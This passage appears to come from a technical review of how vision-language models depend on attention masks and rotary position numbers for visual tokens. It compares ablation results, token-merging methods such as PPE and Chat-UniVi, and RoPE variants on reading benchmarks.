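They mainly studied segmentation, the task of assigning each part of an image to a category such as wall or floor. They trained a linear probe to classify each visual token from its vector inside the decoder. With CLIP, the bidirectional mask raised accuracy for the first token by 14.35 percentage points over the causal mask. The difference shrank over the next tokens, and the two masks gave comparable results after the early positions, so a visual token evidently needs only a modest number of visible neighbours.

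This suggests that the mask plays a limited part in the damage from a token shuffle. In any order, only the first few slots lack context. These hold the top left corner of the image in raster order, and a few patches from anywhere after a shuffle. If one of those patches contains a digit, the model might misread it, but most of the text would be unaffected. Reading could still be more sensitive than segmentation, because interpreting a token for part of a word depends on one particular neighbour, while a patch of wall can be identified from many others.

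### Switching off attention among visual tokens

A more drastic test removes all attention among visual tokens. The causal mask between them then has no effect, so reordering them also doesn't change the model's output if they keep their position numbers. Those numbers affect only how text tokens attend to the image.

Kim and colleagues ran the same test as Fan and colleagues, with very different results:

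| Model | Reading score, normal | Reading score, no attention among visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B decoder | 27.4 | 10.7 |
| Kim and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B decoder | 31.8 | 27.6 |
| Fan and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.9 | 35.4 |

Kim and colleagues average their scores over five benchmarks and Fan and colleagues over three, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the losses still differ widely. The 3B model lost most of its ability to read text. Its OCRBench score fell from 32.3 to 3.7 and its TextVQA score from 42.4 to 11.6. Its general score also fell by 15.7 points, which suggests that it failed to learn to use images properly in general, not only when reading text. The 7B model lost 4.2 points on reading and 1.5 on the general benchmarks, so attention among visual tokens seems to matter more for reading than for most other tasks.

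The large loss in locating objects that Fan and colleagues report is uncertain because their tables are inconsistent. The main table lists the score of 37.2 for the model without attention among visual tokens. The appendix lists it for a model with the feed-forward layers switched off for visual tokens, and its scores for switching off attention average 50.6. One of the tables must have its labels swapped. The average reading score is 35.4 in both cases, so the error doesn't affect the small loss in reading.

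The two 7B models keep most of their reading score without any attention among visual tokens. The causal mask cannot supply information about order in that case, so the information must reach the answer through the differences in position number between text tokens and visual tokens, through position information inside the visual tokens, or both.

### Keeping positions when tokens merge

The strongest evidence on position numbers comes from work on compression. Token merging shortens a sequence by grouping similar visual tokens and replacing each group with its average. The average needs a position number, even though the tokens it replaces came from different places.

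Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PPE*, introduced Positional Preservation Embedding, which lets one merged token carry several original positions. RoPE rotates different parts of a vector separately, so each part can use a different position. If D is the number of dimensions and the token carries K positions, the number used in dimension d is

$$
\hat{m}_d = m_{k,d} \quad \text{for } d = (k-1)\frac{D}{K} + 1, \dots, k\frac{D}{K},
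$$

where m_k is the position of the k-th member of the group. With M-RoPE, the method divides the time, row and column parts of the vector in the same way, with K = 8. On the receipt, a token that merged TO and TA would use TO's row and column in some dimensions and TA's in the others.

Huang and colleagues compared PPE with Chat-UniVi, a merging method that they say gives merged tokens more or less random position numbers. Both versions remove 55% of the visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. PPE changes only the position numbers, so before fine-tuning both versions have the same merged tokens in the same sequence. The table lists the score with Chat-UniVi's position numbers first, then the score with the preserved positions.

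| Benchmark | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, no merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (English) | 81.5 → 82.3 | 84.9 → 84.7 | 85.9 |
| TextVQA | 37.6 → 73.8 | 57.7 → 77.1 | 79.5 |
| ChartQA | 18.7 → 67.1 | 49.6 → 74.5 | 80.0 |
| DocVQA | 19.6 → 66.2 | 52.5 → 76.8 | 89.4 |
| OCRBench (out of 1,000) | 307 → 598 | 535 → 691 | 761 |

Wrong position numbers hardly affected MMBench scores but ruined text reading, much as shuffling the tokens lowered chart scores but did not affect most benchmarks. The wrong position numbers alone were responsible for the reading failures, because the sequence and causal mask stayed the same. In the fine-tuned models, preserving positions recovered 82% of the score lost to merging on ChartQA, 89% on TextVQA and 66% on DocVQA.

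These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that long vectors suppress the effect of position numbers. Qwen2.5-VL has long visual vectors, yet changing only the position numbers lowered its ChartQA score by 48 points.

However, PPE both replaces random position numbers with meaningful ones and stores several positions per token, which a token shuffle never does. Two other comparisons suggest that the meaningful numbers matter more. PACT, another merging method, already gives each merged token the position of its group's centre, and adding PPE to it raised scores on TextVQA and both versions of MMBench by less than a point each. Huang and colleagues also tested PPE with a single position per token (K = 1), though only on video. This version achieved 1.2 points of the 2.0-point average gain over Chat-UniVi.

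PPE also helped less with VisionZip, which keeps most of its remaining tokens unmerged. Without fine-tuning, DocVQA rose from 84.0 to 85.6 and ChartQA from 79.7 to 80.7. PPE's benefit therefore depends on how badly the original method treats positions. The gains over Chat-UniVi are not typical of PPE; they are large because wrong position numbers had done so much harm.

Fine-tuning reduced that harm. With Chat-UniVi's position numbers, it raised ChartQA by 31 points and DocVQA by 33, compared with 7 and 11 when positions were preserved. The model apparently learned to rely less on position numbers and more on other cues, which could include position information inside the tokens. Huang and colleagues also trained the vision encoder, which may have learned to output more of that information. But with Chat-UniVi's position numbers, the model was still 25 points behind on ChartQA after one pass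 through about 300,000 images.

### One position number or three

Qwen2.5-VL uses M-RoPE, while the LLaVA models in the shuffling experiments use ordinary RoPE, so the two families may not depend on position numbers in the same way. *Circle-RoPE* compares the two schemes directly in a LLaVA-OneVision model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained once with each. The scores were almost the same. On MathVista they were 35.7 with ordinary RoPE and 35.4 with M-RoPE, and on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, they were 32.2 and 32.6. MathVista includes charts, but neither benchmark mainly tests reading, and a model this small may get much of its score without using the layout.

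If the similarity also holds for reading, a decoder can work with either numbering scheme as long as it is consistent. This would fit the version of the sequence view in which the decoder learns regular steps, because both schemes, unlike random numbers, have regular steps.

Changing the scale of the position numbers has a different effect from scrambling them. *MODIX* (2026) presents a method that rescales them at inference, without training. Across the models tested, average scores rose by 3.1 points on DocVQA and 2.8 on ChartQA, but also by 3.8 on AI2D and 3.2 on ScienceQA. So the benefit is not specific to reading, unlike the harm from Chat-UniVi's numbers.

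Position numbers also determine the distances among visual tokens and the distances between text and visual tokens. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* describes a disagreement over whether text-to-image distances help the decoder connect language with places in the image or arbitrarily bias it towards some regions. Circle-RoPE reflects the latter view, placing visual tokens on a ring so that they are all equally distant from any given text token. The two 7B models without attention among visual tokens can use only text-to-image distances, which suggests that these distances matter a lot for reading. PPE restored both kinds of distance at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed to its gains.
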